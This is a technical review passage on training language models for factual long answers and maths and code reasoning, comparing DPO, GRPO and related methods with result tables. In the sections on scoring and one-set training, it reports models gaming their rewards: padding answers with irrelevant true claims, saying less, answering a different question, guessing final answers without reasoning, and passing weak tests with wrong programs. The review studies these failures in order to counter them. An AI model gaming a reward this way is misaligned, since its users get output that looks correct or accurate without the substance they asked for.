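Researchers still use these losses for summarisation, although none of the recent studies here uses CONSEQ's exact combination of human positives and sampled negatives. Besides the work of Lee and colleagues, one example is *SCURank* (2026), which describes training a small summariser with BRIO's loss on summaries from several large language models. It ranks the summaries by the pieces of information each contains. Another is the unlikelihood training in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*.

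The recent work most similar to CONSEQ is *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* by Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026). They had each model write two similar summaries of an article and scored both with two metrics that take little compute. One measures similarity to the source, and the other estimates whether the source implies the summary. They discarded the 27% to 37% of pairs on which the metrics disagreed and trained on the rest with DPO. The method needs no human references.

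The table shows AlignScore on XSum and Reddit posts before and after this training, and how often a ChatGPT model preferred the new summaries to the old ones for overall quality.

| Model | XSum: before | XSum: after | XSum: preferred | Reddit: before | Reddit: after | Reddit: preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4% | 84.9 | 94.2 | 47.2% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44.2% | 89.6 | 93.8 | 46.8% |
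| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0% | 91.4 | 93.5 | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (7B) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39.0% | 89.1 | 90.9 | 40.8% |

The largest gain was for BART-large on XSum, where CONSEQ had done poorly. FactCC rose there too, from 65.7 to 83.3. Nan and colleagues had measured only 23.6 for a very similar starting model, so the two studies must have computed FactCC differently. That is another reason to give little weight to the fall in FactCC reported in 2021.

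Ye and colleagues' larger gain may be partly due to discarding pairs of summaries on which their two metrics disagreed and to using pairs of similar summaries. BART-large reached an AlignScore of 71.4 with only the first metric, 79.7 with only the second, and 78.5 with both but without discarding disagreements, so most of the benefit of a second metric came from removing doubtful pairs. When one summary in each pair came from random sampling, as CONSEQ's negatives did, AlignScore rose only to 72.0 instead of 86.6.

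The newer models gained little on XSum and lost more often in the comparison of overall quality. According to ChatGPT's explanations, the new summaries left out details that the old ones included. Leaving out details is another way to avoid errors, and the annotators saw the opposite in CONSEQ's summaries. Ye and colleagues did not report how much their models copied.

Larger models also make fewer mistakes to learn from. In the span-level study, GPT-4o found unsupported passages in 64% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries by Llama-3.2-1B but only 17% of those by Llama-3.1-8B.

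## Results in long answers from large language models

When a chatbot writes a biography from memory, there is no source article to compare it with, so researchers score the answer by splitting it into claims and looking each one up. Most experiments that trained models on these scores reduced false claims, often without losing true ones, but some models raised their scores by padding their answers or saying less. Training on fresh samples reduced errors more than training on fixed pairs of good and bad answers, but it also did more damage when the reward measured only accuracy.

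### Checking an answer claim by claim

FActScore, a metric from 2023, uses one language model to split an answer into atomic claims, which are statements of a single fact each. A second model then decides whether Wikipedia supports each claim, and the score is the share of supported claims. The metric is meant to measure factuality, but strictly speaking it measures agreement with Wikipedia.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, illustrate the first step with a machine-written text that calls Yo-Yo Ma a renowned flutist born in Paris in 1951. Ma is a cellist born in 1955, so only one of the three claims, the birthplace, is right, and the text should score 1/3.

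VeriScore, a later metric, extracts only claims that a search could verify and looks them up on Google. It can also take into account how much an answer covers. If $F$ of an answer's $T$ claims have support, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, compute

$$P = \frac{F}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{F}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. $K$ is the median number of supported claims in different models' answers to the same kind of question. If an answer makes 20 claims, 15 of them are supported, and $K = 25$, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and $F_1$ is 0.67.

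These checks take a lot of time, computation or money. Professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes per biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed the automatic metrics on 50 answers. When the calls ran one at a time, FActScore took 198 seconds and 52 searches per answer. VeriScore took 235 seconds and 33 searches, and its models processed about 336,000 input tokens. Running the calls in parallel reduced both times to about 11 seconds.

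The resources needed for scoring favour contrastive training on a fixed dataset, which scores each answer only once, over reinforcement learning, which must score new answers at every step.

### Preference pairs from sampled answers

Tian and colleagues built such a dataset without human references. They had Llama-1-7B write ten biographies of each of 288 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. They compared every pair of answers to the same prompt, which gives up to 45 pairs per person, and used the one with the higher FActScore as the positive example. They trained on these pairs with DPO.

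The table shows the average numbers of correct and wrong claims per answer, as reported in the paper's 2024 version. "Before" refers to models fine-tuned by likelihood training on the sampled answers.

| Model and task | Correct: before | Correct: after | Wrong: before | Wrong: after | Error rate: before | Error rate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.5 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 30.4% | 18.8% |
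| Llama-1, medical | 10.0 | 12.6 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 40.0% | 25.4% |
| Llama-2, biographies | 13.5 | 19.3 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 31.3% | 12.0% |
| Llama-2, medical | 10.7 | 13.3 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 37.3% | 19.1% |

The number of correct claims rose in every row, so these models didn't reduce errors by giving less information. Human raters confirmed the improvement in the first version of the paper, which used smaller test sets. They judged 85% of the claims in Llama-1's biographies correct after training, up from 58%, and 84% of those in its medical answers, up from 66%. The answers may have become less fluent, since GPT-4 rated the new ones more fluent in only 33 of 100 comparisons.

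The method helped less with Llama-2-Chat, a model that Meta had already trained as a chatbot. Its error rate on biographies fell from 22.6% to 17.9%, but its number of correct claims also fell slightly, from 21.4 to 20.0. One possible reason is that the pairs came from Llama-1 and didn't contain the chatbot's own mistakes.

Tian and colleagues also tried a score that needs no documents. They turned each claim into a question, asked Llama-1 the question 20 times and measured how often the answers agreed. Training on pairs sorted by this score lowered Llama-1's error rate on biographies to 18.1%, about the same as with FActScore. But the model made only 9.7 correct claims per biography instead of 14.5, a difference that the error rate doesn't measure.

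*FLAME* (2024) builds its pairs in the same way. The better answer in a pair usually still contains errors, and DPO makes these more likely along with the rest of the answer. To remedy this, *Mask-DPO* (2025) learns only from the true sentences in the better answer and the false sentences in the worse one.

### How models game the score

Getting one fact right is much easier than getting 50 right, but both answers have perfect precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper first released in August 2025, designed a reward to block this shortcut and others. For an answer with $F$ supported claims out of $T$, the reward is

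$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the starting model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control how much detail and relevance count. Output in the wrong format gets −1.

The second term rewards detail, but the logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before. With $\lambda = 0.01$, going from 20 to 40 supported claims adds only 0.007 to the reward.

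Rewarding detail also gives a model more reason to answer a different question from the one asked. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. In the extreme case, a model could score very well by answering every question with the same Wikipedia article. The third term is meant to prevent this.

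The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most accurate answers, which taught it to reason before answering. They then trained it with GRPO, using four newly generated answers to each of about 4,000 questions. The original VeriScore code took two minutes per answer, so scoring these 16,000 answers one after another would take 22 days. A parallel version took less than five seconds per answer.

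The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answers to those of the starting model.

| What the reward measures | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
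| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail as well as precision gave the highest precision and the lowest win rate. The model padded its answers with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question, much as a summariser can raise its consistency score by copying. The relevance term fixed this, with precision less than two points lower than when precision alone was rewarded. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the model trained on precision and relevance as their main result, so their headline numbers don't involve the detail term.

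Surprisingly, rewarding precision alone did not make the model's answers shorter. The 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero may have helped, because it also lowers the reward for very short answers. An answer whose only claim is correct earns 0.5, while one with 50 correct claims out of 50 earns 0.98.

The final evaluation used a different judge and different fact-checking models from those used in training, so the model is less likely to have learned only the quirks of one scorer. However, no people checked the answers.

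### An all-or-nothing reward

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a simpler reward called binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). An answer scores 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. A verifier model checks the whole answer at once, which makes scoring two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

Padding an answer does not raise its reward under Binary RAR. An answer with nine true claims and one false one has a precision of 0.90, and adding ten true but generic claims raises it to 0.95. Both versions earn 0 until the model removes the false claim.

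But the incentive to say less is stronger. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 30 claims passes only 21% of the time, while "I don't know" always passes. Only the KL penalty in the training objective counters this incentive. When Chen, Asai and colleagues cut the penalty to a third in one experiment, the model wrote very short and uninformative answers.

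They compared several training methods on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. The DPO pairs and the VeriScore reward were both based on the share of supported claims. The AlpacaEval win rates, which measure general chat, are again adjusted for length.

| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Likelihood training on the most accurate samples | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7% |
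| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The low AlpacaEval score with the VeriScore reward resembles the low win rate that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found when they rewarded precision alone. The description of the VeriScore baseline includes no relevance term, so Binary RAR has probably beaten only the precision part of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward.

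Binary RAR shortened the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6. The number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so almost all the claims the model left out were wrong or unsupported.

On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model said it didn't know 55.2% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had learned when not to answer but hardly any new facts.

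### Rewarding what the model already knows

Li, Wang and colleagues reward completeness more directly. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the base model, check the claims against Wikipedia and collect the supported ones in a checklist. They also train a small model on the checked claims to predict whether a claim is true. The main part of their reward is

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4} R_{\text{recall}} + \tfrac{1}{4} R_{\text{precision}} + \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{truth}}$$

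$R_{\text{recall}}$ is the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly. $R_{\text{precision}}$ is the same share among only the items the answer addresses. $R_{\text{truth}}$ is the average truth score of all the claims in the answer. Smaller terms cover format, length and general quality. Scoring an answer takes about two seconds because all the searches happen before training.

They tried different weights on Qwen2.5-14B. Recall and precision below come from LongWiki, a benchmark of questions based on Wikipedia. The win rates against the base model come from LongFact, a set of questions that take several paragraphs to answer.

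| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.661 | 0.435 | |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truth | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| Truth only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

Rewarding truth alone nearly halved recall. With the checklist alone, the model won 95% of comparisons even though its precision fell slightly on both benchmarks. A high win rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge model can rate a fuller answer higher even when it is no more truthful.

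The checklist contains only facts that the base model can already produce. This limits the method, but it also avoids a risk that comes with CONSEQ's use of human references as positives. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't know made it hallucinate more.

### Fixed pairs or fresh samples

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also trained their fine-tuned model with DPO. They scored ten answers to each question and chose the pair with the largest difference in precision. They required the two answers to be similar in length, because accurate answers tend to be shorter and the model would otherwise learn to write less. The resulting model had a precision of 67.8% and made 25.7 supported claims per answer, close to the main GRPO model's 68.1% and 29.0. But its win rate was 37.8%, compared with 54.4% for the GRPO model.

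This comparison is unfair to DPO because its pairs reflected only precision, while the GRPO reward also included relevance. The GRPO model trained on precision alone is a better match. It had a precision of 69.7%, 30.0 supported claims and a win rate of 43.5%. Training on fresh samples still did better than DPO on all three measures, but about two-thirds of the original difference in win rate came from the relevance reward.

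Li, Wang and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, using the same reward for DPO and GRPO. They started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Training | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.503 | 0.532 | |
| DPO, FActScore | 0.502 | 0.538 | 47.2% |
| GRPO, FActScore | 0.472 | 0.647 | 29.6% |
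| DPO, checklist and truth | 0.505 | 0.584 | 56.9% |
| GRPO, checklist and truth | 0.663 | 0.597 | 79.3% |

GRPO changed the model much more than DPO did. With the fuller reward, it beat DPO on every measure. With FActScore, it gained precision but lost recall, and its answers did much worse with the judge. The Qwen3-8B results of Chen, Asai and colleagues show the same pattern. With the VeriScore reward, GRPO removed more errors than DPO but harmed general chat far more. DPO's fixed pairs therefore seem safer when the reward is incomplete, and GRPO's fresh samples seem better when it covers everything that matters. The precision-only comparison of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues is an exception, because GRPO had the higher win rate.

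None of these experiments tested the intermediate option of periodically drawing new DPO pairs from the updated model. Chen, Asai and colleagues suspect that old data was the main problem with their DPO run, because the preferred answers still contained errors that the model kept learning.

### Editing answers instead of rewarding them

Calibration-aware generation, the method of Luo and colleagues, trains a model to label the reliability of its own reasoning and leave the doubtful parts out of its answer. The model first writes out its reasoning and an answer. VeriScore checks each reasoning step, and a threshold turns the scores into labels such as "reliable" and "unreliable". GPT-5 then edits the answer, removing or softening whatever depends on unreliable steps and adding nothing new. The main training stage uses likelihood training on the labelled reasoning and the edited answer, without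 negatives or a reward.

Luo and colleagues compared this with their own runs of the two reinforcement learning methods. The table shows averages over five benchmarks for the models used in the two original papers. They describe the full three-part reward for the VeriScore runs.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: precision | Qwen3-8B: recall | Llama-3.1-8B: precision | Llama-3.1-8B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
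| Starting model | 60.2 | 79.4 | 62.9 | 67.7 |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 63.0 | 80.6 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 62.6 | 81.0 |
| Labelled reasoning and edited answers | 70.8 | 73.1 | 70.4 | 79.0 |

The reinforcement learning results are very different from those in the original papers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had raised the precision of Llama-3.1-8B by 23 points, but in the new runs precision barely changed and recall improved instead. On biographies, Binary RAR had originally raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 23.8% to 54.2%, but this time it fell from 30.7% to 29.6%.

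Some of the difference may come from the setup. Luo and colleagues trained on questions from Reddit and started with a Llama model that they first had to teach to reason. The results of reinforcement learning also depend heavily on settings such as the KL penalty, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. GPT-5 both edited the training answers and checked the final ones, which could favour the new method. For now, the size of the gains from factuality rewards is less certain than it appeared in the original papers.

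The studies also differ in how well they rule out that models became more accurate by saying less. Tian and colleagues found more correct claims after training, as did Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Chen, Asai and colleagues found about the same number of correct claims as before, among far fewer claims overall. These gains therefore hold after accounting for detail, though none of the three studies compared answers of exactly the same length.

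The evidence for calibration-aware generation is weaker. The Qwen3 models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter, while recall for Qwen3-8B fell by only six points. But recall stops rising once an answer has $K$ supported claims. If $K$ is 20, a model that cuts its supported claims from 40 to 20 still has a recall of 1, so the answers could have lost more detail than the table shows.

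## Positive and negative samples in reasoning training

A maths problem with a known answer is much easier to score than a biography, because the verifier only has to compare the model's final answer with the correct one and give a reward of 1 or 0. With such rewards, GRPO contrasts a positive set with a negative set, much like CONSEQ. Researchers have since tested what each set contributes by training on only one of them.

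### GRPO as a contrast

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation. For each problem, the model writes a group of $G$ solutions, often eight. The verifier marks each one, and GRPO standardises the rewards within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{SD}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and SD is the standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution then gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one a weight of −0.58. The update raises or lowers the probability of every token in a solution according to this weight. If all eight solutions are right or all are wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the group has no effect.

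*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) proves that this is a contrast between two sets. Let $q$ again be the model's success rate on the problem. A success has weight $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and a failure has weight $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. Successes make up a share $q$ of the samples, so their total weight is

$$q \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

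The failures' total weight is equally large, with the opposite sign. Without the KL penalty, GRPO therefore maximises

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \sqrt{q(1-q)} \left( \bar s_+ - \bar s_- \right)$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average score of the successes and $\bar s_-$ that of the failures. A solution's score is the average over its tokens of the clipped ratio between the token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the solution.

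Unlike CONSEQ, GRPO takes both the good and bad outputs from the model's own samples and keeps renewing them. CONSEQ weights all problems equally, the true gradient weights them by $q(1-q)$, and GRPO's weighting is between the two. GRPO gives a problem with a 1% success rate about a fifth of the weight of a problem with a 50% success rate, compared with a twenty-fifth under the true gradient.

### ConSPO and likely mistakes

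The same paper identifies two weaknesses in GRPO's contrast. First, the scores measure how much a solution's probability has changed, not how probable it is. If the tokens of a right solution rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.55 while those of a wrong one stay at 0.80, GRPO's gap widens, but the wrong solution is still more probable. Second, GRPO gives every failure in a group the same weight, however likely the model is to repeat it.

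The paper's alternative, ConSPO, scores each solution by its average log probability per token:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

It then compares each of the $N_+$ right solutions with all the wrong ones in its group through a softmax:

$$J_{\text{ConSPO}} = \frac{1}{N_+} \sum_{i=1}^{N_+} \tau \log \frac{e^{(s(y_i^+) - m)/\tau}}{e^{(s(y_i^+) - m)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(y_j^-)/\tau}}$$

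The margin $m$ grows from zero to 0.01 early in training, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights depend on the scores. If $P_i$ is the fraction inside the logarithm, right solution $i$ gets the weight $(1 - P_i)/N_+$, which shrinks as its score rises relative to those of the wrong solutions. The weight on a wrong solution is proportional to $e^{s(y_j^-)/\tau}$, so the update penalizes the most probable wrong solutions most.

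The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of competition maths problems.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ConSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.0 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.4 | 30.3 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.7 | 55.1 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.8 | 49.1 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | | 60.2 | 63.0 |

On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best of six other GRPO variants reached an accuracy of 42.8. Replacing the softmax with a plain difference between average scores lowered ConSPO's accuracy from 44.4 to 42.7, still 2.7 points above GRPO. Keeping the softmax but using GRPO's ratio scores gave an accuracy of 43.4.

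The softmax may help for a different reason than the one given in the paper. The experiments used a temperature of 10, which makes the weights on different mistakes almost equal. If the tokens of one wrong solution have a typical probability of 0.8 and those of another 0.7, the first gets only 1.3% more weight. At a temperature of 0.1 it would get 3.8 times as much, but low temperatures make training less stable, according to the paper.

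A temperature of 10 does change the balance between problems. If the weights within a group are nearly equal, the total weight on the right solutions is about $N_-/(N_- + 1)$, where $N_-$ is the number of wrong ones. This total is 0.88 when one of eight solutions is right and 0.50 when seven are, whereas GRPO's factor is 0.33 in both cases. ConSPO therefore gives hard problems more weight relative to easy ones than GRPO does, which could explain part of its gain, though the paper doesn't test this.

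*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a separate finding that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. It describes training a second model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, to use as negatives.

### Training on one set only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on only their correct solutions or only their incorrect ones. The models wrote eight solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Positive-only training gave correct solutions a reward of 1, and negative-only training gave incorrect solutions a reward of −1.

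They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ solutions is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 also depends on diversity, because a model that writes the same wrong solution 256 times gains nothing from the extra attempts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent:

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
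| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Positives only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Negatives only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Negatives, with positives at weight 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, negative-only training came within a point of GRPO's accuracy without reinforcing any correct solutions, and it did not reduce the original model's pass@256. Positive-only training also raised accuracy but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. The AIME results at 256 attempts are less reliable because AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

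The difference is surprising because the two objectives are mathematically the same. Positive-only training maximises the success rate $q$, and negative-only training minimises the failure rate $1 - q$. Their rewards differ only by a constant baseline, which doesn't change the average REINFORCE update on fresh samples. In the example where A and C are right and B is wrong, both methods change the logits of A, B and C by 0.14, −0.21 and 0.07 on average.

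The individual updates differ, though. When positive-only training samples A, it raises A's logit by 0.8 and lowers C's by 0.1, although C is also right. When negative-only training samples B, it lowers B's logit by 0.3 and raises A's by 0.2 and C's by 0.1. Negative-only training stops once the model writes only A and C, but positive-only training keeps reinforcing whichever output it samples, so the model can drift towards one of them by chance.

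Zhu and colleagues describe the same mechanism for single tokens, where a penalty moves probability mostly to tokens that were already likely. This squeezing effect does less harm here than in gradient ascent on improbable negatives, because the model has just sampled the negatives, so most of their tokens are fairly probable. Other details of the experiment may also have contributed. For example, it used each batch of samples for four updates, and a baseline does matter on old samples.

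Negative-only training eventually fails too. After hundreds of updates, performance dropped noticeably, but giving positives a weight of 0.1 prevented this.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that the result holds only for some models. They repeated the comparison on three models with different maths problems, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train on both sets. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each set alone raised the training reward, but less than both together, and negative-only training only matched DAPO's pass@32. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from another model's solutions, training on either set alone made reasoning worse.

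Qwen3-8B-Base failed in different ways when trained on positive or negative samples alone. With only positives, its reward fell sharply, then recovered as the model learned to guess answers without working them out. The verifier checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution. With only negatives, the reward fluctuated without lasting progress, and the model eventually produced garbled text. The penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens, and some went to irrelevant ones.

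The two studies agree more closely about diversity. In both, training on positives quickly reduced the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, while training on negatives kept entropy high. Tang and colleagues also found that positives made solutions shorter and negatives made them longer. Models trained on negatives used more word sequences that had not appeared earlier in training, while those trained on positives reused more sequences from earlier correct solutions.

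The best balance between positive and negative samples is also uncertain. Zhu and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 on positives, while Tang and colleagues got their best validation results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by weighting positives half as much as negatives. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, only the ratio of the two weights seemed to matter.

Tang and colleagues then varied the weights of individual tokens. Entropy rose when they put more weight on improbable tokens in right solutions or on probable tokens in wrong ones. Penalising improbable tokens in wrong solutions more heavily lowered entropy, as expected from the squeezing effect. Their method, A3PO, puts extra weight on the two kinds of token that raise entropy, then gradually removes the extra weight because keeping it too long made training collapse. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, A3PO averaged 40.4 over five benchmarks, compared with 36.3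 for DAPO and 37.4 for the weighting that Zhu and colleagues proposed.

### Given solutions as positives

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its sampled solutions are wrong. With eight samples and a 1% success rate, this happens 92% of the time. CONSEQ avoided this by using human references as positives. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) revived this idea with LUFFY, which replaces one of the eight samples with a correct solution written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

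LUFFY subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the model's own seven solutions are all wrong, the given solution has a weight of 7/8 and each wrong one has a weight of −1/8. If six of the seven are right, the given solution's weight falls to 1/8, and if all seven are right, it is zero. The model therefore imitates the given solution only when at least one of its own is wrong. In the three-output example, LUFFY, unlike CONSEQ, would not change a model that always writes A.

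The given solution comes from another model, DeepSeek-R1, so an unbiased update would need importance weights. These require DeepSeek-R1's probability for each token, which stored solutions don't include, and the two models may also tokenize text differently. Yan and colleagues set this probability, the denominator of the weight, to 1 for every token. Each token's weight is then $p_t$, its probability under the model in training.

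This gives the least weight to the tokens that the model most needs to learn. In early experiments, the model mainly reinforced the parts of the given solutions that it already found likely, and its entropy fell quickly. LUFFY therefore replaces $p_t$ in the objective with

$$f(p_t) = \frac{p_t}{p_t + 0.1}$$

which changes the weight on the gradient of $\log p_t$ to

$$\frac{0.1\, p_t}{(p_t + 0.1)^2}$$

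| Probability of the token | Weight in likelihood training | Weight with denominator 1 | Weight in LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.139 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.090 |

LUFFY puts the most weight on tokens to which the model assigns a low but not negligible probability. The update is still biased, because the weight no longer depends on the probabilities DeepSeek-R1 assigned to the tokens it wrote. The weighting is better understood as a rule for choosing which tokens to imitate.

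Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 problems and tested it on six maths benchmarks and three on other subjects:

| Training | Maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Likelihood training on the given solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on own samples | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Likelihood training, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

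Adding the given solutions without the function $f$ gave a maths average of 44.4, slightly lower than with the model's own samples alone. Using the function raised the average to 47.8, and also removing the clipping on the model's own samples raised it to 50.1.

Providing solutions made the clearest difference when the model was weak. When Llama-3.1-8B trained only on its own samples, it learned on an easier set of problems, but its reward collapsed to zero on a harder set. With LUFFY, which also trains on provided solutions, the reward rose steadily on both sets.

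The advantage over two-stage training is in doubt. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that bugs affected the software Yan and colleagues used for likelihood training, and concludes that likelihood training followed by reinforcement learning does better than mixing the two. It also describes HPT, which uses likelihood training on a given solution when all of the model's attempts fail, and uses GRPO otherwise. In HPT's experiments, plain likelihood training on the given solutions worked at least as well as an off-policy reinforcement learning update. If these results hold, given solutions are still useful for problems the model can't solve, but LUFFY's special weights may be unnecessary.

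*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) explores another option, which is to give the model only the beginning of a stored solution and train it on its own continuation. The model writes the part that earns the reward, so that part needs no correction for coming from a different source.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

The verifiers discussed so far have been reliable, at least about final answers. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) study verifiers that can prove an answer wrong but not right. For example, a program that fails a unit test has a bug, but one that passes two public tests may still fail on other inputs. The table shows how often such verifiers were wrong about answers from Qwen3-4B before training.

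| Benchmark | Check | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that the check caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code) | Public tests | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | Public tests | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests (code) | Public tests | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | Format and basic rules | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | The model looks for its own errors | 46.3% | 12.5% |

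Rejections were far more reliable. The tests and rules never rejected a correct answer, and 95.8% of the answers the model rejected on OlympiadBench were wrong.

TACO's tests rejected most wrong programs, but most of the programs they accepted were still wrong because correct programs were rare. The figures imply that about 94 of every 100 programs were wrong. About 11 of those passed the public tests, along with the 6 correct programs, and GRPO would reinforce all 17.

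NOPO, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, trains only on failures. For a group of $G$ answers, $c$ of which pass the check, the loss is

$$L_{\text{NOPO}} = \frac{c}{G} \cdot \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i:\, r_i = 0} \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta = 0.1$. Apart from the factors in front of the sum, a failure starts with a weight of 1. The weight drops to 0.54 when the failure's log probability has fallen by 10 and to 0.01 when it has fallen by 50, a much slower decline than in TOPR. The factor $c/G$ reduces the weight of groups in which few answers pass. If none pass, NOPO ignores the group, because lowering the failures would only move probability to answers that might be just as bad.

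Training without the positives can still favor wrong outputs that pass the check. Suppose C in the three-output example is a wrong program that passes the public tests. Before the factor $c/G$ is applied, lowering B still raises C's logit by 0.07 on average, the same amount as training on the accepted outputs. But C never gets the increase of 0.9 that it would get if the model sampled it and received a reward. Training on CodeContests with NOPO reduced the share of passing programs that were wrong from 20.7% to 16.6%, while GRPO increased it.

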